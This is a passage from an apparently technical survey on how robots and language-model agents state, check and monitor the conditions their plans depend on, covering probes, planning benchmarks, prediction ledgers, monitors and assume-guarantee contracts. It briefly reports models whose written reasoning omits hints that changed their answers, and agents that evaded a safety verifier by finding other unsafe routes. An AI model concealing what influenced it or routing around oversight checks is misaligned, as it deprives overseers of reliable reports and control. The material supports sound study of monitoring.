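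If an agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. The robot that moved from the homes to the office would still choose as if 98% of drawers opened. An auditor could compare that figure with the actual rate in the office before the robot pulled any drawers.

### Why choices yield probabilities and not conditions

The procedure gives a number for one state and one action. As with the probabilities that a world model predicts, the observer can't tell from the number what it depends on. If the lock is part of the state, the observer can run the procedure once for a locked drawer and once for an unlocked one. Values of 0 and 1 would then show that the lock is a condition. But the observer has to think of the lock first, because the procedure doesn't indicate which conditions to test.

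A hidden lock can even make the observer's estimate of the probability wrong. Suppose 80% of drawers are locked, the robot can't tell which, and a locked drawer stays locked for all 50 pulls. Then either every pull on a given drawer works or none does. "$k$ or fewer openings" has an 80% chance of coming true for every $k$ from 0 to 49, so a sensible robot always bets on it. The observer would conclude that the chance of opening a drawer is about zero, when it is 20%.

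*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided the failure rate is below 50%. Its use for recovering hidden conditions is limited because the goals in the proof refer to the true state, including parts that the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. People generally give robots goals of this kind, such as a picture of a closed drawer. Which probabilities an observer could still recover with such goals is an open question.

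### Looking for the plan inside the network

Researchers with access to an agent's activations, the numbers its network computes to choose an action, can look for the planned future state directly. They train a probe to predict some feature from the activations, then change the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. This intervention tests whether the agent uses the information, since a probe alone shows only that the information is present.

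In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues recovered plans from the activations of an agent that plays *Sokoban*. In this game the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had learned from rewards alone and had no explicit world model. The researchers could still use simple probes to read from its activations which squares it would later step onto and in which direction it would later push the boxes. When they wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something comparable in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model already had features active for a word that could end that line. When the researchers suppressed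 those features, the model ended the line with a different word.

These experiments find the plan but not its conditions. A route across a *Sokoban* board shows where a box should end up, but not which squares have to stay empty for it to get there. Interventions could reveal some of these conditions. If a robot's network represents whether a drawer is locked, a researcher could switch that feature to "locked" and see whether the planned actions now include fetching a key. If they do, the plan depends on the lock, but a negative result is hard to interpret because the robot may be ignoring the lock or the researcher may have changed the wrong numbers. This test can't be run if the network doesn't represent the lock.

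Richens and colleagues add two objections to probes. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe. A probe may also need retraining whenever the agent or its environment changes, whereas their method needs only the agent's choices. They concede that a probe can succeed where their method fails. An agent that knows a lot about drawers but plans badly would make poor choices, and an observer who saw only those choices would underestimate what it knows.

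### Asking a language model for its assumptions

A language model can answer "What does your plan assume?" in plain words, with very little computation. The answer is useful only if the model represents the conditions its plan depends on, uses them in planning, and reports the ones it used.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) provides evidence about whether models apply the conditions they are given. The study gave four language models 50 planning tasks in five domains. The models read each task in ordinary English, while a formal description hidden from them determined whether each action was allowed. The English text included the requirements of every action, so the models only had to respect the preconditions, not discover them. In one domain, for instance, the text stated that a server must have space available before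 it can take on more traffic.

When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, between 46% and 64% of their plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompting method, contained an action whose requirements were not met. The best combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks.

When the models instead acted one step at a time and could look at the current state whenever they liked, the best result was 16 of 40. This setting is no harder in principle, since an agent could still write the whole plan first and then carry it out. But only 7% of actions came directly after a look at the state, and about two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action that wasn't allowed.

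Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and they wrongly reported that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. When one of these models reported that a plan was impossible, it was therefore usually right, but the fact that it produced a plan was almost no evidence that a plan existed.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried a version in which a second call to the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. Forbidden actions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had little chance of catching a false belief about that state. Asking a model to check its own assumptions is likely to fail for the same reason, unless it gets new information to check them against.

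The study never asked the models to list their assumptions, so it offers only indirect evidence about self-report. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all far behind the models of late 2026. It excluded models trained to reason at length, which may do much better. An earlier result cited in the study suggests that early reasoning models still had trouble with impossible tasks, since o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

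Even a model that respects every condition may not report the ones it relied on. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention such hints more often, but a test of self-report still needs evidence of what influenced the answer that doesn't depend on the model's explanation. In this experiment, the evidence was that the answer changed when the hint was added.

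A developer can also test the assumptions behind a plan by changing facts in the prompt and checking whether the plan changes. Suppose a household robot that plans with a language model lists two assumptions: the drawer is unlocked and the lamp is on. If the robot produces the same plan when the prompt says the lamp is off, either the lamp doesn't matter or the robot is ignoring something that does, and a trial in a simulator can show which. The developer can then change facts that the robot didn't list. If the plan changes when the prompt puts the mug's handle on the other side, the robot left out a condition.

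This is interrogation again, but the questions start from the model's own list. The list can save a lot of work, because a language model may well include jammed cutlery when the developer hasn't thought of it. Once somebody has written a condition down, a program can also check it before the robot acts, whether or not the model was relying on it.

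## Checking conditions during execution and keeping an audit record

A robot with a written list of conditions must still decide which ones to check. Tugging at a drawer to see if it opens takes a few seconds, and a plan with twenty conditions could need twenty such tests. A world model can predict some of the results, but a plan that relies on a wrong prediction may fail. The robot can also keep checking conditions while it acts. A program can record how each prediction turned out, so that the robot and its users later know which kinds of prediction to rely on.

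### Looking up facts before committing to a plan

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) uses a world model's predictions to rule out candidate plans, but not to approve one. The agent keeps verified facts from observation separate from beliefs predicted by the world model. A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each. If a precondition is still unresolved, the world model uses the verified facts to estimate the probability $\mu$ that it holds, with an uncertainty $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is close to 50% or $\sigma$ is above a threshold, the agent checks the precondition in the environment. Otherwise it records the prediction as a belief and drops every plan that requires the opposite.

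Suppose an agent has one plan for an unlocked drawer and another for a locked one. If its model confidently predicts that the drawer is unlocked, the agent drops the second plan. Before it can carry out the first, a verifier checks that every precondition is a verified fact or follows from verified facts, and a belief such as the model's prediction doesn't count. The published algorithm has no step for looking up a fact after the model has predicted it, so unless something else has verified that the drawer is unlocked, the verifier rejects the plan and the agent has to plan again.

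Let $Q$ be the set of facts that the agent verified after the start, and let $\varepsilon(p)$ be the highest probability that its answer for fact $p$ is wrong. Qu proves that

$$\Pr(\text{the plan is feasible}) \ge 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p).$$

If five lookups are each wrong 1% of the time, the plan has at least a 95% chance of being feasible, however bad the world model is. But the proof assumes that the verifier never approves an infeasible plan, which requires the language model to have listed every precondition. If it didn't list that the drawer must be free of jammed cutlery, the agent won't check for a jam. The drawer could also be locked after the check, so the agent replans if an action fails or an observation contradicts a precondition that the plan still needs.

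On ALFWorld, a benchmark of 134 simulated household tasks, the method succeeded in 98.7% of tasks and the best earlier agent, WALL-E 2.0, in 98.3%, a difference of about half a task. On ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, the method scored 61.36 on tasks of a kind seen in training and 58.62 on unseen ones. WKM, which predicts missing facts without verifying them, scored 60.12 and 54.75. The verifier's value is clearer from a test without it, in which the failure rate on ALFWorld rose from 2% to 9%. The agent's success rate started at 88% and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from failed episodes.

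### Comparing predictions with observations

A program can compare the plan's predictions with sensor readings while the robot acts. PLANEX did this after every action by looking for a true kernel in its triangle table. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), the agent attaches expected facts to each skill in its plan and tests them when the skill ends. For example, its plan may assume that two blocks are glued together and will rise as one. If the blocks separate, the sequence stops, and the agent can change the plan, gather more information or edit the program it uses as a simulator.

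Such a comparison can also determine how long to follow a plan. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) deals with models that predict a future video together with the actions that lead to it. A learned verifier compares the predicted future with the real camera images as the robot acts, and the robot replans when they diverge. On six real manipulation tasks, average success was 13.33% higher than when the robot always carried out 64 actions before replanning, and each task took 2.33 seconds longer. Another system, Foresight, learns to recognise failing runs from their final outcomes alone. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, people therefore don't have to mark when each failure began.

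A mismatch is evidence that some condition has failed, but the robot may detect it only after the mug has fallen. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibrating a model's probabilities can't make up for a variable the model lacks, and that a program should monitor the critical assumptions themselves during operation.

### Monitoring the designers' assumptions

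Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, had designers write down what each part of a robot's software assumes. In one case study, a simulated robot had to reach its charger in a maze, with a camera overhead. The mapping software assumed that the robot was blue, that the charger was red and that nothing else had those colours. The path planner assumed that only the robot moved, and the controller assumed that the robot drove straight at the expected speed.

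The designers wrote an alignment checker for nearly every assumption, though not for the camera's position. Each checker is a small program that measures how well its assumption currently holds. They also wrote progress checkers, which track quantities such as average speed, to catch the effects of assumptions they had missed or couldn't test. Designers can also derive monitors from a formal contract, but here they relied on their knowledge of the software.

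The robot then predicts its total time for the task as

$$\hat T = t + C\,\eta,$$

where $t$ is the time already spent, $C$ is the time that the rest should take if every assumption holds, and $\eta$ is a correction learned from earlier runs. To find $\eta$, a program looks up the past moments with the most similar checker readings and computes how much longer than planned the robot took from there. Suppose 60 seconds have passed, the planner expects 100 more, and the limit is 220. If the robot took 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as long as planned in the three most similar cases, the predicted totals are 180, 210 and 260 seconds. Two of the three are within the limit, so with equal weights the chance of success is 67%.

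In four mazes, the number of violations detected per unit of time correlated strongly (0.78 to 0.89) with the time the robot needed. The alignment checkers were most useful early in a task. When the researchers added noise to the camera image after 60 seconds, the prediction based on alignment checkers fell at once, while the prediction based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then.

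A robot can detect that a condition has been violated and still mispredict the effect. In another run, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the training runs had included only milder damage, so the robot went on predicting success for some time. A follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), added an estimate of the probability that the robot's prediction is correct.

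### Combining several monitors

Suppose a plan depends on two conditions, and separate monitors estimate the probabilities that they hold at 90% and 80%. The robot needs to combine these into a single probability that the plan's conditions hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem for systems that engineers had proved safe under stated assumptions. The researchers calibrated each monitor, then combined the outputs in several ways. In this example, multiplying the probabilities gives 72% and averaging them gives 85%. The average is a poor choice when the plan needs both conditions, because it would still be 50% if one condition were certain to hold and the other certain to fail. The product assumes that the conditions are independent, so it is too low when they usually fail together.

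Errors in the monitors add up. If two monitors each output a 90% probability that their condition holds, and each can be off by 5 percentage points, then under the paper's independence assumptions, the probability that both conditions hold is only guaranteed to be at least $0.85^2 \approx 72\%$.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the combinations on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each system, one monitor checked the current or starting state and the other checked whether the system moved as the model predicted. They scored each monitor and combination by how often it rated a safe case above an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The product of the two monitors' outputs scored 0.78 on the car, where the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and 0.82 on the underwater vehicle, where they scored 0.80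 and 0.66. A Bayesian combination, which requires recordings of both monitors together, scored 0.92 on the underwater vehicle but only 0.76 on the car. The assumptions were well chosen, since when they failed, the car stayed safe in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%.

### The assumptions that nobody listed

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) object in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that nobody can list every assumption behind a complex system, let alone test them all. The tests could take more computation than the decisions they protect, and designers can't know in advance which violations will matter. A violation doesn't always cause a failure. In the paper's running example, a doughnut delivery truck has to avoid a motorcycle gang, and it could still get through with a bad plan if the motorcycles broke down.

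One proposal is to assess the agent's overall competence using five indicators: whether it has understood what the user wants, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning algorithm finds good enough plans, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how well it has done on similar tasks. To assess the likely outcomes, a program simulates the task many times and compares the results with a standard that a person has set. In an experiment, 255 people decided whether to send out a delivery truck, and those who received reports on both the likely outcomes and the quality of the planning completed more deliveries than the other groups. Repeating the simulations takes a lot of computation, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, repeat the assessment only when a quick statistical test shows that observations no longer fit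 the model.

The objection to listing assumptions is sound, but the alternative also has a weakness, because its simulations use the agent's own model. In the office where half the drawers are locked, a robot whose model comes from the homes would open 98% of the simulated drawers and rate itself highly competent. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that such self-generated data may be untrustworthy. The other indicators, especially past experience, could correct the rating, but the paper gives detailed methods only for likely outcomes and planning quality. A list of assumptions, though incomplete, also has the advantage of showing the user which condition failed.

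### A ledger of predictions

A robot can gain evidence about its own predictions by recording whether they come true. The EU's AI Act requires event logs for high-risk systems, but an ordinary robot log doesn't show which decisions depended on a world model's prediction or whether that prediction came true. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a record that shows both without changing the world model. It works in five steps.

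1. When the planner is about to use a prediction, the program freezes it as a claim, together with a rule for what will count as correct. For a robot that pushes objects, the claim might be that a cylinder will end up within 4 centimetres of a certain point.
2. When the robot can observe the outcome, the program settles the claim as correct or failed. If the robot never observes the outcome, the claim stays pending.
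3. The program discards outcomes for which it can't separate the model's error from an error in the sensors or in the robot's estimate of its own position.
4. It adds each settled claim to a count for the operating condition, the region and the horizon. The condition might be the type of object or the amount of clutter.
5. Before the planner uses another prediction of the same kind, the program estimates from these counts how likely it is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, the robot shortens its plan or takes a closer look.

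The rule in step 1 must allow for variation that no model can predict. Li and colleagues found that pushed objects varied by about 3.4 centimetres for this reason. With a tolerance of 2.5 centimetres, about half the claims of even an otherwise accurate model would fail. The rule must also test the quantity that the planner uses. For example, if the planner uses an object's final position, the length of its path is irrelevant.

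The estimate in step 5 starts from the share of settled claims that were correct. If a category has fewer than 25 settled claims, the program merges it with similar ones until there are enough. In most of the experiments, a logistic formula then combined this share with the amount of evidence behind it and with signals about the current prediction, such as the model's confidence.

The record also works with models whose predictions people can't read. Li and colleagues used adapters of about 200 lines to attach it to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2-AC. For the last two, a claim is correct if the predicted latent state is close enough to the one the encoder computes from the real observation. On camera images from a real robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC's one-step claims were correct between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the type of object.

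### When to rely on a prediction

Let $p$ be the probability that a prediction is correct, $C_{\text{look}}$ the cost of checking first, and $C_{\text{burn}}$ the cost of relying on a prediction that fails. Relying on it without a check costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{burn}}$ on average, which is less than the cost of looking if

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{look}}}{C_{\text{burn}}}.$$

If a failed prediction takes ten times as long as a look, the robot should rely only on predictions that are more than 90% likely to be correct. On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues measured 4.0 seconds for a look and 21.7 seconds for a failed prediction, which gives a threshold of 81.6%. The rule covers one decision at a time and assumes that a look shows whether the prediction is correct.

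The threshold also determines how fast the robot adapts to a new place. Suppose a robot with a 90% threshold has opened 980 of the 1,000 drawers it pulled in homes, and it now moves to the office, where half the drawers are locked. If it keeps a single count for all drawers, it has to pull more than 200 office drawers before its overall success rate falls below 90%. If it keeps separate counts for homes and offices, it switches to the office rate, about 50%, after 25 pulls there.

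Keeping a separate count for each category helps only if somebody has thought of the relevant distinction, because people choose the categories. In simulated navigation, Li and colleagues compared useful categories with random ones, each with about 11,000 settled claims. The useful categories made the estimates much better at separating good predictions from bad ones, while the random categories gave no improvement over a single overall count. Finer categories also need more data. In a simulated test with a small flying robot, only 6 or 7 of the 39 categories ever reached 25 settled claims.

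### Does the history pick out the right predictions?

When the flying robot used a weak world model, the ledger cut the number of failed predictions it relied on by 62%. The robot reached its goal in 68% of episodes with or without the ledger. Refusing predictions at random would also reduce the number of failed ones the robot used, so Li and colleagues compared the ledger with a program that randomly refused the same share.

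In ten new runs of a simulated pushing task, the ledger's failure rate per prediction used was 4.8 percentage points lower than that of random refusal (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7). The ledger also needed fewer test touches. Its task completion rate was 2.9 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. In simulated navigation, the ledger's advantage over random refusal was 0.3 points, which could also be due to chance.

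Another comparison removed the stored history but kept everything else, including the signals about the current prediction. In simulated navigation, at the same refusal rate, removing the history raised the failure rate by 2.2 points, but the robot reached its goal 8 points more often. The researchers estimate that keeping the history is worthwhile in that environment unless an unfinished task is worse than about 110 failed predictions. In the pushing task, the threshold was about 14.

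None of this directly tests the predictions that the ledger refused, because a robot normally observes outcomes only for the plans it carries out. To test them, Li and colleagues carried out a random share of the refused plans in simulation. With the two stricter thresholds, 31% to 34% of the refused predictions failed, compared with 17% to 21% of the accepted ones. The refusals were therefore better than chance, though about two-thirds of the refused predictions would have been correct.

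A robot that never tries what it has refused can also be slow to notice that conditions have improved. If the office manager unlocks every drawer, a robot that has stopped pulling drawers gathers no new evidence. In ordinary simulated navigation, 64% of refused claims were still settled within the same episode because the robot came to see the place concerned. Where extra obstacles led to many more refusals, only 4% to 5% were settled within the episode. Even within a category, the plans a robot carries out may differ from those it passes over. With the weak flying-robot model, predictions for candidate plans failed about 10 percentage points more often on average than predictions for plans the robot had carried out, so the record understated how often predictions for untried plans would fail.

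### The record on a real robot

Li and colleagues used the ledger on a real arm that pushed objects across a table. From the logs, they could reconstruct all 1,062 occasions on which the robot had used a prediction, including the estimate at the time and the evidence behind it. Of these predictions, 949 were settled, the program had discarded 108, and 5 were still pending when their episodes ended. An auditor could trace every decision, but about one prediction in ten had no usable outcome. The replay is evidence that the record was complete, but it doesn't show that the robot relied on the right predictions. Almost none of the warm-up predictions failed under the test's generous tolerance of 9 centimetres.

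A second study used 4 centimetres and the 81.6% threshold, and relied only on the share of correct predictions. In one episode, the robot began with a record of 52 correct predictions out of 52 for cylinders. The next prediction was correct, and then twelve in a row failed. That left 53 correct out of 65, or 81.5%, so the program refused the next prediction and had the robot probe the object. By then the robot had only one action left, and it didn't reach its goal.

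The mechanism worked in this episode, but it responds slowly to new failures when the robot has a long record of correct predictions. If the robot had begun with 520 correct predictions, 118 failures in a row would have been needed to trigger the refusal. The threshold was also more precise than the evidence. With 65 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 89%, but the rule uses only the point estimate.

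Over the main 63 episodes, the ledger did not improve the robot's results.

| Rule for relying on predictions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 18 of 21 | 163 seconds |
| Always rely | 20 of 21 | 117 seconds |
| Refuse some at random | 21 of 21 | 105 seconds |

A badly designed check was part of the cause. When the program refused a prediction, the robot tested the object with a short push, which at first could stop before reaching slippery objects. After the researchers lengthened the push, the robot completed all 11 remaining tasks with the ledger, 11 of 12 when it always relied on predictions, and 12 of 12 with random refusals. These numbers are too small to rank the three rules.

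The bookkeeping takes less than a millisecond per prediction, but looking takes much longer. The 81.6% threshold assumed a look of 4 seconds, whereas the lengthened test push in this study took 27.4 seconds on average, slightly longer than an ordinary push. If a failed prediction still wasted 21.7 seconds, the rule would put the threshold below zero, and the robot should never have stopped to look.

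## Stating conditions in a contract

Engineers state a plan's conditions for buyers and other programs in an assume-guarantee contract, a pair of statements $(A, G)$. The assumption $A$ describes what the environment must supply, and the guarantee $G$ describes what the system delivers if $A$ holds. For a robot that puts a mug in a drawer, $A$ might be "the drawer is unlocked" and $G$ "the mug is in the closed drawer within 60 seconds".

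Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treat $A$ and $G$ as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is everything that happens in one run. A system $M$ meets the contract if each of its behaviours $[\![M]\!]$ satisfies $G$ or falls outside $A$:

$$[\![M]\!] \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}$$

The guarantee applies only to runs in which the drawer is unlocked. If the drawer is locked, the robot meets the contract whatever it does, whether it leaves the mug on the table or throws it across the room.

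### Guarantees that are easy to meet

A developer can make any guarantee easier to meet by narrowing the assumption. Suppose a robot works in the office where half the drawers are locked. It puts the mug away in 98% of runs when the drawer is unlocked and in none when it is locked. The room is empty in a tenth of the runs, whether or not the drawer is locked. The table compares four contracts for this robot, all with the guarantee that the mug ends up in the closed drawer.

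| Assumption | Runs in which it holds | Runs that meet the contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49% |
| The drawer is unlocked | 50% | 99% |
| The drawer is unlocked and the room is empty | 5% | 99.9% |
| The drawer is both locked and unlocked | 0% | 100% |

The robot puts the mug away in 49% of runs whichever contract its developer chooses. The third contract guarantees a high success rate, but only for 5% of runs.

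Xiao and colleagues' software checks that at least one behaviour satisfies the assumption. This rules out the last contract but not the third. It also can't detect an assumption that is possible in general but false in a particular office. A buyer should therefore ask how often the assumption holds where the robot will work, and how often the guarantee holds in the runs where it does.

### A separate verdict for failed assumptions

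By the definition above, a robot that succeeded and a robot that faced a locked drawer have both met the contract. ContrAgent, the software by Xiao and colleagues, separates the two cases. It checks the tool calls of language-model agents, reading the record of a run one action at a time, and gives each contract one of three values:

- "idle" if the assumption has failed and nothing that happens later can repair it
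- "fail" if the guarantee has failed beyond repair and the assumption has not
- "active" in all other cases

A contract for an agent that handles refunds might state the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent will stay within the authorised limit. If the data is invalid, the guarantee does not apply and the contract is idle. If the data is valid and the agent exceeds the limit, the contract fails. A guarantee can also require a later action, such as a confirmation after each refund. The contract then stays active until the agent sends the confirmation, and fails if the session ends without one.

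This automatically distinguishes a locked drawer from a wrong prediction, if a program can check the assumption. However, a late failure of the assumption can hide an earlier failure of the guarantee. Suppose the contract assumes that nobody touches the mug for 60 seconds. The robot breaks the mug after 10 seconds, so the contract fails. After 30 seconds, a colleague picks up the pieces. The assumption has now failed too, so the final verdict under the published formula is "idle", and the robot is not blamed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that when an assumption concerns later events, blame remains conditional until the end of the run. Recording the time of each failure would let an auditor see which came first.

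In a test on customer-service tasks with written procedures, the system correctly blocked 98% of forbidden tasks with ContrAgent, up from 32%. The agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 91% without supervision. When a second language model judged every call instead, the system blocked just as many forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones. The test is good evidence for checking guarantees this way, but it did not measure how well the idle verdict assigns blame.

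Blocking an agent's unsafe actions may not be enough to make it useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Carrying a proof into the world

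Engineers often prove a guarantee about a model of a system instead of the system itself. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a rule for when such a proof applies to the real world. Let $m$ be the model, $x$ the data and other materials used to build it, $w$ the real system and $e$ its environment. With $\models$ standing for "satisfies", the rule is

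$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (w, e, m, x \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$, and the assumptions $A$ linking the model to the world hold, then the real system satisfies $G$. One such assumption is that the robot's camera images come from the same distribution as its training images. If they don't, the proof is still correct, but it applies only to the model. A contract for a robot that plans with a learned world model has to include these assumptions as well as facts about the environment, such as the lock.

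Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machines. They labelled each assumption by subject, often giving it more than one label. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as the mathematical form of the model or its accuracy. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, 7.1% the environment and other agents, and 6.0% the starting state.

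Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Although a robot usually has to detect obstacles to be safe, perception accounted for a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare for every kind of guarantee. Most papers treated a network as just another mathematical function, which makes it hard to tell whether the network was responsible when a system fails. The few exceptions typically described properties set in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input.

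Sensing assumptions can be stated precisely. For example, the safety guarantee of Yang and Ozay's (2021) controller holds if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. Li and colleagues want other researchers to report similar limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. They also want each paper to make clear whether its guarantee depends on the starting state.

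The survey counts what researchers wrote, which may differ from what engineers check. Page limits may explain some omissions, and Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing or neural networks under their broadest modelling label. Even so, a reader who has only the paper can't tell whether the unstated conditions held.

### The weakest assumption on a neural network

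If nobody has stated what a neural network must get right, a program can sometimes work it out from the rest of the system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

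The researchers could not model every effect of light and weather on the camera, and the network was too complex to verify, so they left both out and described the controller and the aircraft's movement as a machine with a finite number of states. In the simplest version, the aircraft has three possible positions (left, centre and right) and three possible headings, so the network can produce nine different estimates. The method has six steps.

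1. Check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct. This exposes any faults in the controller.
2. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and add an error state that the machine enters whenever the aircraft breaks a limit.
3. Hide everything except the estimates, because a monitor on board may have no access to the aircraft's true position.
4. Mark as an error every state from which the machine can reach the error state before the next estimate. By then, no output from the network could prevent it.
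5. Group together the states that the same sequence of estimates could lead to. If any state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
6. Remove the error state and every step into it, and put no restriction on sequences that can never occur. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

The result is called the weakest assumption because no looser condition on the estimates alone would guarantee safety. A monitor that also had access to the true position could use a looser condition.

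For example, suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly estimates that it is pointing left. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. Going straight or turning right again would now break a limit. The assumption therefore allows only the three estimates that make the controller turn left. These are the correct estimate, "right of the line, pointing right", and two harmless errors, "right of the line, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right".

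Păsăreanu and colleagues list error rates for one version of the network, measured on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as in their model, the network's estimate in this situation is fully correct 31% and safe 74% of the time. Testing the network for accuracy would therefore greatly understate how often it keeps the aircraft safe here.

The assumption can also serve as a monitor. A program tracks the network's estimates through the assumption's states and stops the system at the first estimate that violates the assumption. The assumption had seven states in the simplest version and 301 in the version with 303 possible estimates, which took 82 seconds to compute. A separate check confirmed that, in the model, the monitored aircraft never broke a limit.

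The drawback is that the monitor often stops the aircraft. At the listed error rates, the controller mistakenly turns right at the first step 29% of the time, and the monitor would intervene within two steps about 8% of the time. As the journey gets longer, the probability of a stop approaches 1, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The guarantee also depends on the finite model of the aircraft's movement. If the taxiway were icy, the aircraft could slide off even if the monitor had allowed every estimate.

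Lighting also affects a network's accuracy. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They point out that once a network violates its contract, the contract can't be used to calculate how safe the system is. They instead measure the network's errors separately for each lighting condition and use them to calculate the probability of an accident. This gives no absolute guarantee, but it is useful even when the network is imperfect.

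### Combining proofs, tests and specifications

Few systems allow a proof of everything. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine computer-checked proofs, simulated tests and assumptions supplied by the user, such as a manufacturer's specification for a sensor. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound on the probability that some part of the system meets its contract, along with a level of confidence in that bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, then both hold with a probability of at least

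$$p_1 + p_2 - 1,$$

however their failures are related. Applied repeatedly, this rule gives the 60% lower limit for twenty conditions at 98%. The confidence levels multiply, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent.

One case study is an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the result is accurate even if the camera is wrong. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes. Vin and colleagues proved that the distance estimate was accurate in those scenes and tested only the other 65%.

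With the proof, eight hours of simulation showed with 99.8% confidence that the car kept a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system without the proof gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of the scenes and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. In both cases, the proof allowed the same amount of testing to support a stronger claim about safety, without making the car or the drone any safer.

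That claim depends on the sensors meeting their specifications and on an assumed figure for how well the brakes work. Vin and colleagues also note that their tests support conclusions only about the simulated system. When they merge two contracts, a run in which neither assumption holds counts as a success, as in the table of four contracts. They limit this problem in their case studies by pairing the contract for good sensor conditions with a second contract for all other conditions.

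### Contracts between the steps of an agent

A language-model agent often follows a workflow, a written list of steps, and each step can have its own contract. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses each step's instructions to list the facts that the step needs and the facts that it should establish. A program in Lean, a proof-checking language, then checks whether earlier steps provide everything that each later step needs. Goal regression is similar but works backward from the goal. The Lean check assumes that the language model can complete each step whenever the step's needs are met. After a run, further checks test whether it completed each step.

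The twelve workflows in the main experiments contained 1,460 such facts. Programs could check 1,302 of them (89%), either in Lean or with an external tool, such as a script that tests a web address. The other 158 needed a language model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a software fix was complete. This doesn't mean programs could check 89% of what matters to the user. A program can confirm that the agent wrote a report to the right file, but a user may care more about whether the report is correct.

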